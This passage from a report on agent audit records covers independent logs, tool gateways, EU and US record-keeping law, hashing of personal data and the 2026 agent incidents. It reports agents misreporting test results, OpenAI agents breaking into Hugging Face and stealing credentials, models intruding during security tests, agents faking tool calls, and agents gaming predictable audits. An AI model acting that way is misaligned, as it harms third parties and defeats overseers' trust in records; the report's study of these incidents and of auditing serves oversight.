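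The ledger needed both parts. In another experiment, the harness gave the model the same false test result that it wrote in its record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The log of programs held the test's real exit code, a number showing whether the test had passed, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to misreport.

The ledger is only as trustworthy as the people who run it. To check their own ledger, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched exactly. The insurer could use the same kind of evidence for the neighbour's letter. If its model provider had kept the request from 12 November, that copy would show whether her number was in it, and nobody would have to rely on the harness.

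Few developers are set up for such a comparison. Dai and colleagues surveyed sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three had an append-only log, written by that same software, and the other thirteen had no such log. The survey used a language model to assess each framework from its source code. A second model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other, but no person rechecked this particular finding.

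The experiments covered coding tasks of seven minutes or less, run by one operator. An insurer would need comparable records for email, payments and databases, and for some runs that last much longer. The basic finding probably carries over to these cases, because it depends on who wrote the record and very little on what the agent was doing, but the detection rates may be different.

### Where to write the record

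The harness is one of four places where software can write down an agent's actions.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The model's input and replies, tool calls and their results | Actions that it fails to log, and later effects in other systems | Storage |
| Tool gateway | The agent, the user, the tool, the arguments, and whether policy allowed the call | Calls that bypass it, and whether the change lasted | A short delay for each call, and routing every tool through it |
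| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | What the agent was trying to do, and what happened on other companies' machines | Large volumes of low-level entries that somebody must interpret |
| Receiving service | The request as it arrived, and its effect | Attempts that never arrived, and the reason for the request | Getting every service to log and share its records |

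For many companies, a gateway is the most convenient way to keep a second record, because one gateway can cover many tools. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on Kubernetes, puts a gateway between the agents and all their tools. The gateway checks arguments as well as tool names, because a tool allowed to resize a service could also scale it down to zero. It logs every call with its decision and a trace identifier.

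Nian and colleagues use Aegis, a tool of this general kind, as evidence that such control is practical. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. In tests it blocked all 48 attacks the researchers collected and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 95% of calls were delayed by 14.7 milliseconds or less. A run with 40 tool calls would take about a third of a second longer, while a single reply from the model can take 1 to 30 seconds.

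Aegis also produces signed, hash-chained records of the arguments, the output and the decision, which puts it at level 3. But the organisation that deploys the agent would normally deploy Aegis too. If the insurer runs it and holds the signing key, the record is independent of the model's choices but not of the insurer. That might satisfy the insurer's own compliance officer, but a regulator who suspects the insurer would have less reason to trust the record.

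The operating system is further removed from the harness, but its records are harder to read. According to *Right to History* (2026), its ordinary audit tools record system calls, the small requests through which programs open files or use the network, rather than agent actions. Sending one email might produce hundreds of system calls. The standard Linux tool, auditd, also can't show whether its records have been tampered with. The paper's system, PunkGo, records agent actions on a user's computer and protects those records from an untrusted agent. Protecting them from someone who controls the computer would require special hardware.

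For payments and other changes, the receiving service usually has the best evidence, as the ledger did for the double payment. Whether that evidence is independent depends on who needs it. The insurer's payment system is separate from the harness, but the insurer runs both. The bank, the repair firm's mail server and the model provider are independent of the insurer, so their records are stronger evidence in a dispute with it, though harder to obtain.

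### A draft architecture with several writers

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that everyone involved should keep a record. The user's software would record requests and approvals. The agent would record its actions and any work it delegated. Each service would record the request as it arrived, without relying on the agent's description. Shared identifiers would link these records across companies. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the IETF on 7 September 2026, and the IETF has not adopted it.

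A separate auditing service would put the records into a common format, sign them and register them with a transparency log before they left the environment where the agent worked. A transparency log is an append-only list that issues a receipt for each entry and shows every reader the same history. Once the insurer had a receipt for the record of the 14:02 email, nobody could deny that the record existed or change its contents.

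The draft also allows for attestation, which is evidence of what software was running, and in what configuration, when a system made a record. This could help an auditor find out whether the insurer had replaced its harness with a modified version. Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish the two mechanisms because a receipt shows that a record existed, while attestation concerns where it came from. Neither mechanism reveals unrecorded actions.

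Companies could adopt much weaker versions of this design. The draft lets an agent run its own audit store, and lets the computer hosting an agent record that agent's activity. It warns that these choices require more trust in the operator. Its illustrative record of an action also omits the arguments that determine the action's effect, as do the minimum fields in Kasselman and colleagues' draft.

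Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude across all the roles. The insurer controls several of the roles in the claims run, so an outsider would still want at least one record from another company.

### Choosing which runs to compare

Comparing every run with outside records takes work, and obtaining some of those records takes time or money. The insurer might therefore compare only a sample. Theory suggests that how it picks the sample matters.

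*Blindfold* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Gans and Holden about agents that always choose whatever serves their goals best. Random audits deter such an agent only if it can't find out before acting whether it will be audited. Otherwise it has a reason to behave well only in the audited runs. The result is a prediction about idealized agents, not a finding about deployed ones, but it supports the simple precaution of choosing which runs to audit after they have ended.

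*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about models' reports of which factors influenced their answers, rather than logs of actions. If reporting more factors makes an audit more likely, a rational agent has an incentive to report fewer. A minimum chance of audit that doesn't depend on the report restores the incentive to be truthful. A simulated rational agent behaved exactly as predicted. Real language models moved in the same direction, which the paper treats as suggestive evidence.

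If the same logic holds for action logs, the insurer should give every run some chance of selection. If it compared only the runs whose logs contain errors or large payments, leaving out an entry would reduce the chance of a check. It should also draw the sample from a list that the harness didn't write, such as the model provider's billing records, because the harness's own list would omit any run it never logged.

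### When only the text survives

Sometimes the logs have expired and only an agent's text survives, copied into a report, so there is nothing to compare it with. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose putting evidence into the text itself. Their method, implicit execution tracing, gives each agent a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words it might choose next. An auditor who holds the keys can score each stretch of text against them and estimate which agent wrote it.

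With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text units to the right agent, and the signal had no significant effect on the models' accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics. An investigator is more likely to ask which agent caused a failure, and the results for that question are much lower. The researchers tested three ways of using a model to search a transcript for the responsible agent.

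| Search method | Agent names present, no signal | Names removed, no signal | Names removed, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 54% | 4% | 24% |
| One step at a time | 35% | 0% | 22% |
| Repeatedly halving the transcript | 44% | 0% | 22% |

The near-zero results in the middle column are unsurprising, since a transcript without names gives the model no names to choose from. The signal recovers roughly half of the accuracy lost when the names were removed, but the answer is still wrong in more than three-quarters of cases. That is too unreliable to hold anyone responsible without other evidence. Even the full transcript with names gave the right answer only about half the time at best.

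The method works only if the agents used it when they wrote the text, so it can't help with old documents. It also requires control over how the model picks its words, so the insurer, which uses another company's model, would probably need that company to build the method in. The signal weakens as people reword the text, and the researchers did not test it against deliberate removal or forgery. Any signal that remains identifies the writer of a passage, but doesn't show which files the agent read, who received the text or whether a payment went through.

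## What do laws and standards require to be kept, and what limits apply?

Record-keeping laws predate AI agents, and most cover only part of what an outsider would want to know. Data protection law also limits what an organisation may keep. Suppose the insurer in the running example also sells policies in Ireland, so EU law can apply to its agent.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes logging duties only for "high-risk" systems. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds its own agent is usually both.

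| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | The instructions explain how deployers can collect and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatically generated logs that it controls, for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | The same, for the logs that the deployer controls |

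The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to capture events relevant to three purposes. The first is identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. The other two are supporting the provider's monitoring of the system after sale and the deployer's monitoring of it in use.

These purposes come from product safety, and they don't include telling a customer who read his file. If the claims agent were high-risk, its email naming 12 other customers would probably count as a relevant event, because it might show a risk to people's rights. It's less clear whether a routine email to a repair firm would count, and providers could reasonably disagree.

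Article 12 lists minimum fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance (from camera footage, for example).

| Minimum field | What it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | When the system ran |
| Reference database searched | Access |
| Input data that led to a match | Access |
| People who verified the result | Authority |

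Even this list has no field for who received the result or what changed because of it. Article 12 doesn't list fields for any other high-risk system, and Articles 13, 19 and 26 don't add a list. None of these articles expressly requires logs to record the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

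The duty to keep logs also covers only logs that the AI system itself generates. The insurer's mail gateway and payment ledger are separate systems, so their records, which are the independent ones auditors need most, seem to fall outside the duty. Accounting or sector rules may still cover them.

### Which agents the Act covers, and from when

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, by a developer of a tool for signing agent logs, tells readers that their agent is "probably high-risk". That depends on whether the agent's use is listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, which includes screening job applicants and scoring people's credit. The article also lists insurance pricing, but Annex III limits this entry to risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. An agent that settles home insurance claims therefore appears to be outside the list.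 The Act's logging rules could apply if the insurer used the same model and harness to price health policies.

Systems that don't materially influence decisions are exempt. The article sensibly warns that it is hard to argue this exemption covers an agent that calls tools and acts on the results.

The Act now mentions agents by name, but only in a list of codes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act to add Annex XIV, which lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies. Organisations applying to assess high-risk systems use these codes to state which types of system they want to assess, but the code for agentic AI doesn't make any agent high-risk.

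The amendments also delayed the logging duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Help Net Security's article gives the earlier start date of 2 August 2026, which was correct when the article was published.

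Systems already in use by then are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption would cover a health-pricing agent that the insurer put into service in November 2027. It is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Agents change often, and the amended provision has no test for whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. An insurer that planned to rely on the exemption would need legal advice before its first model upgrade.

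### What six months means

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. *Article 19* on artificialintelligenceact.eu has matching wording for providers.

Six months would often be too short. The Pankki S customer asked about events more than four years old. The amended Act also gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, five years from an infringement to act against the operators it supervises. An operator that deleted its logs after six months could face action for another four and a half years without those logs to defend itself.

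Financial institutions have a different rule if EU financial services law governs their internal processes. They must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires. Help Net Security's article says they "can" do this, but Article 26 uses "shall". An insurer subject to that law would need to check it for the retention period.

Other guides get the retention period wrong or apply it to the wrong records. agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 12* gives a one-year minimum for public authorities and EU institutions, which doesn't appear in the official text of Article 26. The Act does set a ten-year period, but it applies to the provider's documentation and not to logs, as the software vendor Flux Point Studios correctly states.

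Claims about tamper-proofing go further beyond the text. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, a product page, offers "immutable audit traces" as a way to comply with the article. Immutable storage may be a good idea, but Article 12 doesn't use the word "immutable" or require signatures or hash chains. The Help Net Security article concedes this, then argues that a log somebody could silently alter has no value as evidence. That seems too strong. An editable log can still be useful evidence if it matches the bank's records, or if it contains an admission that the company would have preferred to remove.

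He also suggests that any system with outside signing keys, a receipt for every action and a verifiable chain will meet the aim of Article 12, but a log could have all three and still omit the events the article is meant to capture. A successful check shows only that it found no tampering, because no check can establish that a log is tamper-proof, as *Auditable Claims* points out.

### Two unfinished standards

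Technical standards may eventually supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the Act. Once the EU formally recognises the European standard as a harmonised standard under the Act, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

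| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest known stage | Final production, with no date given | Out for comment since 28 May 2026 |
| Legal effect now | None by itself | None, and the text may change |
| Approach | General capabilities and a sample data structure | Events grouped by the purposes in Article 12 |

Voting on the international draft ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Smith reported on 5 June 2026 that the standard had just reached the final draft stage. An undated ISO/IEC catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, lists final production steps lasting up to seven weeks, so the standard may already have been published. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists the European draft as "Not Harmonized".

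*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technology association VDE, summarises the international draft. Under the draft, developers would log errors, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Retry records would have helped explain the insurer's double payment. But the draft doesn't impose a fixed schema, and VDE's list of what to log omits recipients and a record's value before a change.

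CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft, has separate clauses on hazardous situations, substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring by deployers. It also covers retention, log protection and privacy. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition, lists a table of "traceability levels" and another that summarises the events to log. None of the headings concerns who received data or what changed in another system, although individual clauses may address these. The May draft covers only logging, whereas the earlier version that Help Net Security's article describes also covered human oversight.

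An insurer building an agent today could reasonably use the drafts as a checklist for recording faults and retries, but it would have to add the recipient, the arguments that determine an action's effect, and the target's transaction number.

### Three rules with more specific questions

What the record must contain often depends more on older laws on personal data, health and securities than on the AI Act, because each of the older laws is based on something a particular person needs to know.

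#### Whose data got out, and who received it?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not an agent is high-risk. Under Article 33, an organisation must generally notify its regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Where possible, the notice must give the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records affected. It must also describe the likely consequences and the organisation's response.

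If a claims handler notices at 9 am on Monday 17 November that the agent emailed 12 customers' claims histories to the repair firm the previous Wednesday, the insurer has until 9 am on Thursday to report the breach. A copy of the email would let it report straight away that 12 customers were affected. With only the default span, the insurer can't tell whether the email contained any personal data, and an engineer could easily spend the three days finding out. The GDPR lets the insurer send details in stages, but also requires it to keep its own record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

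In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches. A company that has a breach should check which version is in force.

Article 15 gives people the right to know the recipients, or categories of recipient, of their data. In a January 2023 case about Austria's postal company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person who asks is generally entitled to know who the recipients are. The organisation can give only categories if it can't identify the recipients, or if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A supplier that processes data on the insurer's behalf is also a recipient. In its letter to the neighbour, the insurer mentions "the company that hosts the AI model" and a company that dries out buildings. If she makes a formal request, the insurer should name the hosting company, and also the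 drying company if that company's server received her number.

Neither article prescribes a log format or a retention period, but the articles affect both in practice, because the insurer can't name a recipient it never recorded.

#### What happened in systems that hold health data?

If an agent handles claims for a US health insurer, HIPAA's Security Rule requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. The rule also requires regular review of records such as audit logs. In their long-standing form, these provisions don't list the fields a log entry must contain, so they don't settle whether an entry should identify each patient whose file the agent opened.

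HIPAA's Security Rule requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, including written policies and records of actions that the rule says they must document. Six years is often quoted as the retention period for audit logs too, but the rule doesn't expressly set it for every system log. Some organisations keep logs that long to be safe, which is reasonable but not clearly required by law. The rule's integrity standard covers the health information itself and doesn't require tamper-proof logs. These details may change, because the US health department proposed a major revision of the rule in January 2025.

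HIPAA's Privacy Rule lets patients ask for an account of certain disclosures of their health information over the previous six years. Each entry must give the date, the recipient, a brief description of the information and usually the purpose. But the right doesn't cover disclosures for treatment, payment or the organisation's healthcare operations, which probably include much of what an AI agent sends when handling claims.

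#### What did the firm tell its client, and has anyone changed the record?

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires US broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients, to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. They must keep some other records, such as ledgers, for six years. If an agent emails a client about a trade, the firm should therefore keep the email itself, not just a trace showing that the email tool ran.

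The rule is also the only one of the three with detailed requirements for protecting electronic records against later changes. Firms once had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase, and vendors' references to "SEC-compliant immutable storage" come from that requirement. Under amendments adopted in 2022, a firm can instead keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also allow the firm to recreate the original record.

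The rule's audit trail comes close to having the fields needed to record a state change, but it covers edits to the firm's records, while the claims agent's most important changes happen in payment systems and other people's mailboxes. The rule also refers to the individual who made a change. If an agent edited the record, a cautious firm would log both the agent and the employee it was acting for.

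### Keeping less

Two GDPR principles constrain a company that wants to keep everything. Data minimisation limits personal data to what the company needs for its stated purposes, and storage limitation restricts how long it may keep that data in identifiable form.

A full trace can hold many copies of the same personal data. After the postcode search, each of six calls to the model includes the rows about 24 customers. If the harness saves every input in full, the trace from one run holds six copies of each customer's row, 144 in total. A thief who couldn't get into the claims database might be able to get the same data from the trace store.

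Flux Point Studios advises developers to log only what the three purposes in Article 12 require, to use pseudonyms where possible, and to keep the log's structure explicit so that it can be examined in a data protection assessment. The last two suggestions are sound. But a log limited to those three purposes could omit the recipient of a routine email, and the insurer would then struggle to answer an access request. The insurer would do better to list every question it has a duty to answer, including those from customers and third parties, and keep only the data needed to answer them.

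**Erasure.** If the neighbour asks the insurer to delete her telephone number, it can probably remove the number from the agent's memory and from any trace that developers no longer need. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs for a legal duty or claim. The insurer may therefore have grounds to keep the entry showing that the repair firm received her number. Deleting that entry could harm her, because nobody could then find out where her number went. The insurer could tell her what it has deleted, what it has kept and when it will delete the rest.

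**Secrecy.** Traces can contain other customers' details, legal advice, trade secrets and what Shi and DiFranzo call proprietary reasoning. The European Parliament and Council's amendments let companies facing a decision by the AI Office see its file, but only on terms that protect other people's business secrets.

An agent's audit records can also be used to monitor staff. The claims agent's log identifies the handler who started each run. From a few weeks of entries, a manager could work out when a handler starts work, how quickly she approves payments and how often she corrects the agent. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that record-keeping for accountability can change how people work, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance. A handler who expects her prompts to appear in an appraisal might stop using the agent for difficult cases,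 or handle them in a tool that keeps no log.

Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It doesn't restrict what the employer can later do with the logs, although data protection and employment law may. In the Pankki S case, the Court of Justice decided that a customer is generally not entitled to the names of employees who consulted his data on the bank's instructions, unless he needs them to exercise his rights. The insurer should still record the handler's identity, because an auditor may need it, but it can leave her name out of the customer's copy.

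### Ways to store sensitive values

An organisation can often keep the evidence without leaving the sensitive value readable.

| Method | What an auditor can check | What a thief can learn from the log alone | How the insurer erases the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw content | Everything | Everything | Delete every copy |
| Redaction | Only what remains | Only what remains | It already has, permanently |
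| Plain hash | Whether a known value matches | Any value that is easy to guess | Delete the hash |
| Keyed hash | Whether a known value matches, using the key | Which entries share a value | Delete the hash, or destroy the key for all of them |
| Encryption with deletable keys | Everything, while the key exists | Size and timing | Destroy the key |

Redaction protects best against theft, but if the software removes the neighbour's telephone number before storing the email, nobody can use that copy to find out whether the firm received the number. A marker such as "telephone number removed" at least shows that the email contained one.

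#### Why a plain hash doesn't hide a date of birth

Like a telephone number, a date of birth has few enough possible values for an attacker to try them all. Suppose the log contains the SHA-256 hash of a policyholder's date of birth, 1984-03-17:

1. The attacker assumes that she was born within the past 100 years, which leaves about 36,525 dates.
2. A program hashes each date in the same format.
3. It compares each result with the hash in the log.
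4. The only match is 1984-03-17.

An ordinary computer can easily compute a million hashes per second, and at that speed it can try every date in less than 0.04 seconds. Combining the date with a postcode slows the search but leaves it feasible. The UK's roughly 1.8 million postcodes give some 66 billion combinations, which would take 18 hours to try at the same speed, or about a minute on hardware that computes a billion hashes per second.

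Developers sometimes add a salt, a random value stored next to the hash. A salt prevents an attacker from preparing one table of hashes for everybody, but one who has the salt can still try all 36,525 dates for each person.

A plain hash can expose details even in a longer text. For example, the insurer might send a standard letter in which only the payment changes. There are only 10 million possible amounts up to £100,000, counting pence, so an attacker who knows the rest of the letter could try each amount and find the one that matches the letter's hash in about ten seconds.

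#### Adding a key

With a keyed hash, the attacker can't test guesses without the key, but the insurer can still look up a number. To answer the neighbour, it would put her number into the standard format, compute the keyed hash and search for matching entries. This works only if every system uses the same format and key, and the protection disappears if the key is kept in the same store as the log.

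Keyed hashes usually remain personal data, since the insurer can link them back to people. The same person also gets the same hash each time, so a thief might notice that one unknown person appears in 40 claims, and could perhaps identify that person from the dates.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends keyed hashes for identifiers but notes that hashes can't replace screenshots that an auditor needs to look at. For those screenshots, Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing cropped regions or only the parts that changed, and removing visible personal data before archiving.

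#### Deleting the key instead of the text

With deletable keys, the insurer encrypts each piece of content and keeps the keys in another system. When it destroys a key, that content becomes unreadable in every copy of the log, including old backups. The hash chain still verifies if it covers the encrypted text. The insurer must also destroy any backup of the key, or somebody could restore the key and read the content.

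Erasing one person's data is harder when a record also contains other people's. The email to the repair firm names 12 customers and includes the neighbour's number. If one key protects the whole email, destroying that key to erase her number also destroys evidence about the 12 customers. The insurer could encrypt her number separately, but its software would first have to find the number in the text. The GDPR doesn't mention key destruction, so the insurer should check that its regulator accepts it as erasure.

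For the claims agent, it seems best for audit entries to record people as keyed hashes, keep times, amounts and companies readable, and leave the full text of messages encrypted elsewhere. Plain hashes are adequate for files with enough unpredictable content, such as scanned photographs.

### How much storage would this take?

Shah and Kathrotia offer an estimate "as an illustration only". It uses 512 bytes per event, a figure from an earlier system for recording agents' actions:

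- 512 bytes × 1,000 events = 512,000 bytes, or about half a megabyte per run.
- 512,000 bytes × 1 million runs = 512 gigabytes, or about half a terabyte per day.

At that rate, six months of records would fill about 94 terabytes and six years about 1.1 petabytes. Their test software produced records averaging 524 bytes, so the size per event is plausible, but the numbers of events and runs are assumptions.

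Most companies would need far less storage. If the insurer's agent completes 1,000 runs a month with 40 events in each, six years of entries would take about 1.5 gigabytes. Storage cost is therefore not a good reason to leave the recipient out of an audit entry.

The estimate excludes screenshots and the full text of messages and tool results. Shah and Kathrotia put screenshots at hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes for a thousand transfers. At 500 megabytes per run, a million runs a day would produce 500 terabytes of images, about a thousand times the volume of the entries. For an agent that works through a browser, images would account for most of the cost and privacy risk.

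### A possible schedule for retention and access

According to VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 would reserve long-term storage for logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The periods suggested below for the home insurance agent follow the same approach, but the insurer would have to justify each one.

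| Record | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audit entries, with recipients, amounts and outcomes | Six years | People in England and Ireland generally have six years to sue over a contract |
| Full text of messages and tool results | Six months after the claim closes | Most complaints about wording should arrive by then |
| Screenshots | 30 days | They are large and show bystanders' data |
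| Sources of notes in the agent's memory | As long as the note exists | An auditor must be able to trace the note |
| Anything relevant to an open complaint or incident | Until it ends | Automatic deletion could destroy the evidence |

The fourth row comes from Shah and Kathrotia, who would keep the parts of a conversation that fed into a memory for as long as the memory exists. This creates an incentive to delete old memories, because a note that the agent keeps for ten years would require the insurer to keep its source for ten years too. If the agent were high-risk and its logs included screenshots, 30 days would normally be too short. Where another law requires the insurer to archive its email, that law's retention period would take precedence for the messages.

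Access should be more limited than retention. According to VDE's summary, the ISO draft calls for rules on who can read, write or delete logs. Outsiders could receive logs only if they have permission and can store and later delete them securely. Shi and DiFranzo describe what different readers need, and the table applies their list to the insurer, with a few additions.

| Reader | Normal access | With a recorded reason |
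|---|---|---|
| Developer | Timings, errors and masked traces | Full content of one run |
| Operator on duty | Current warnings and cases awaiting a person | Entries for the affected run |
| Data protection officer | Audit entries, searchable by person | Full text of relevant messages |
| Auditor | Entries, grants and policy versions | A sample of full messages |
| Regulator | None | What its legal powers cover |
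| Customer | Actions on their own file, and which of them the insurer can still change | A copy of their own data |
| Affected third party | Notice of the action, who authorised it and how to correct it | A copy of their own data |
| Handler's manager | None | Entries relevant to a specific complaint |

Under the 2026 amendments, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation "in accessible language and machine-readable format" through the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. Raw spans with nanosecond timestamps might count as machine-readable but probably not as accessible language, so regulators may need the records in a different form.

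Nobody should be able to delete audit entries by hand as part of their ordinary job. Software can delete them on schedule, with two people approving any exception. The insurer should also log who reads the audit store. When the data protection officer searches it for the neighbour's telephone number, that search also accesses the neighbour's data, and she may later ask about it.

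## What could the records answer after the agent incidents of 2026?

In three cases that became public in 2026, outsiders needed to know what an AI company's agents had read, sent and changed. In June, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public data from a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations while taking security tests.

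All of these agents were running in tests, training or research rather than in customer products, though Anthropic's tests involved an environment run by an outside partner. The developers had kept long transcripts, many of which included the model's reasoning. The cases show that finding an answer can take a long time even with such unusually rich evidence. An ordinary deployer such as the insurer would usually have much less to search, so we can't tell from these cases how well it could investigate an incident.

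### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in an ExploitGym run, but they advise that the run needn't stop |
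| 11 July | An agent first obtains internal data from a Hugging Face production machine |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
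| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the first confirmed access. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion on its own within five days.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs. In June, for example, responders had already noticed that agents were using a shared software store as a message board. OpenAI now believes its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but staff would still have had to act on the alert, and the alert on 27 June didn't stop the run.

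#### How the two companies matched their records

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The stolen credentials served as a correlation identifier, though nobody had designed them for that. Without those stored files, the match would probably have taken longer.

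Hugging Face's reconstruction also depended on some luck. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents used as a base, and matched them to its own platform logs. Most victims of an intrusion won't obtain the intruder's logs. The company deciphered most but not all of the agents' encrypted material, so it may not know everything they sent.

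Hugging Face also had trouble analysing its logs. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse real attack commands. The company switched to a model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

#### What the agents accessed, sent and changed

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. In its later timeline, it identified the customer content as five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym, and also mentioned operational records tied to search queries. OpenAI's report adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories, which Hugging Face's first disclosure had not mentioned.

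Accounts need similar care. One agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had permission to write, and shared the credentials with other agents. OpenAI says that its agents used some of the exposed credentials they found. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. These figures aren't comparable, because the first counts credentials found and the second counts accounts used. An account holder would want to know whether an agent:

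- found her password or token
- tested whether it worked
- read anything in her account
- changed anything there

A test login is a minor event in an attack of this size, but it is still use of her account.

The agents sent private data to at least three places: public datasets on Hugging Face, the outside account, and OpenAI's test environment. The agents' transcripts can't show whether a stranger downloaded a file from a public dataset, but Hugging Face's download logs might.

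The agents also created new containers, which are isolated environments for running software, in two of Hugging Face's connected clusters. They edited a private code repository and opened a draft change, but the draft was closed and its branch deleted without the change reaching production. Someone comparing the code from before and after the intrusion could easily miss that edit. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the agents had added to the public content by publishing datasets of their own.

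#### What METR could and couldn't check

Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They are unusually open about the gaps in their evidence.

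| Evidence | What they had | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI estimates that this is at least 95% of what the agents exchanged through the shared store; the copy dates from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights |
| Transcripts | About 1,300 runs | They cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Times | The approximate start and end of each run | Times of individual actions are reconstructions, which the researchers validated against 20 exact times |
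| Analysis | Over a thousand pages, written by AI agents | The researchers found errors and expect that others remain |

If 70,000 messages and files are 95% of the total, about 3,700 are missing. That gap hardly affects an estimate of how many agents took part, but it matters much more when checking whether any agent sent one particular file.

In more than 7% of the transcripts (about 90 runs), agents faked tool calls, appearing to run one command while running another. All the successful cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests that were easy to spot. They acknowledge that a good enough fake might leave no sign in the transcript, but they would then expect to have seen some attempts of intermediate quality, and they saw none.

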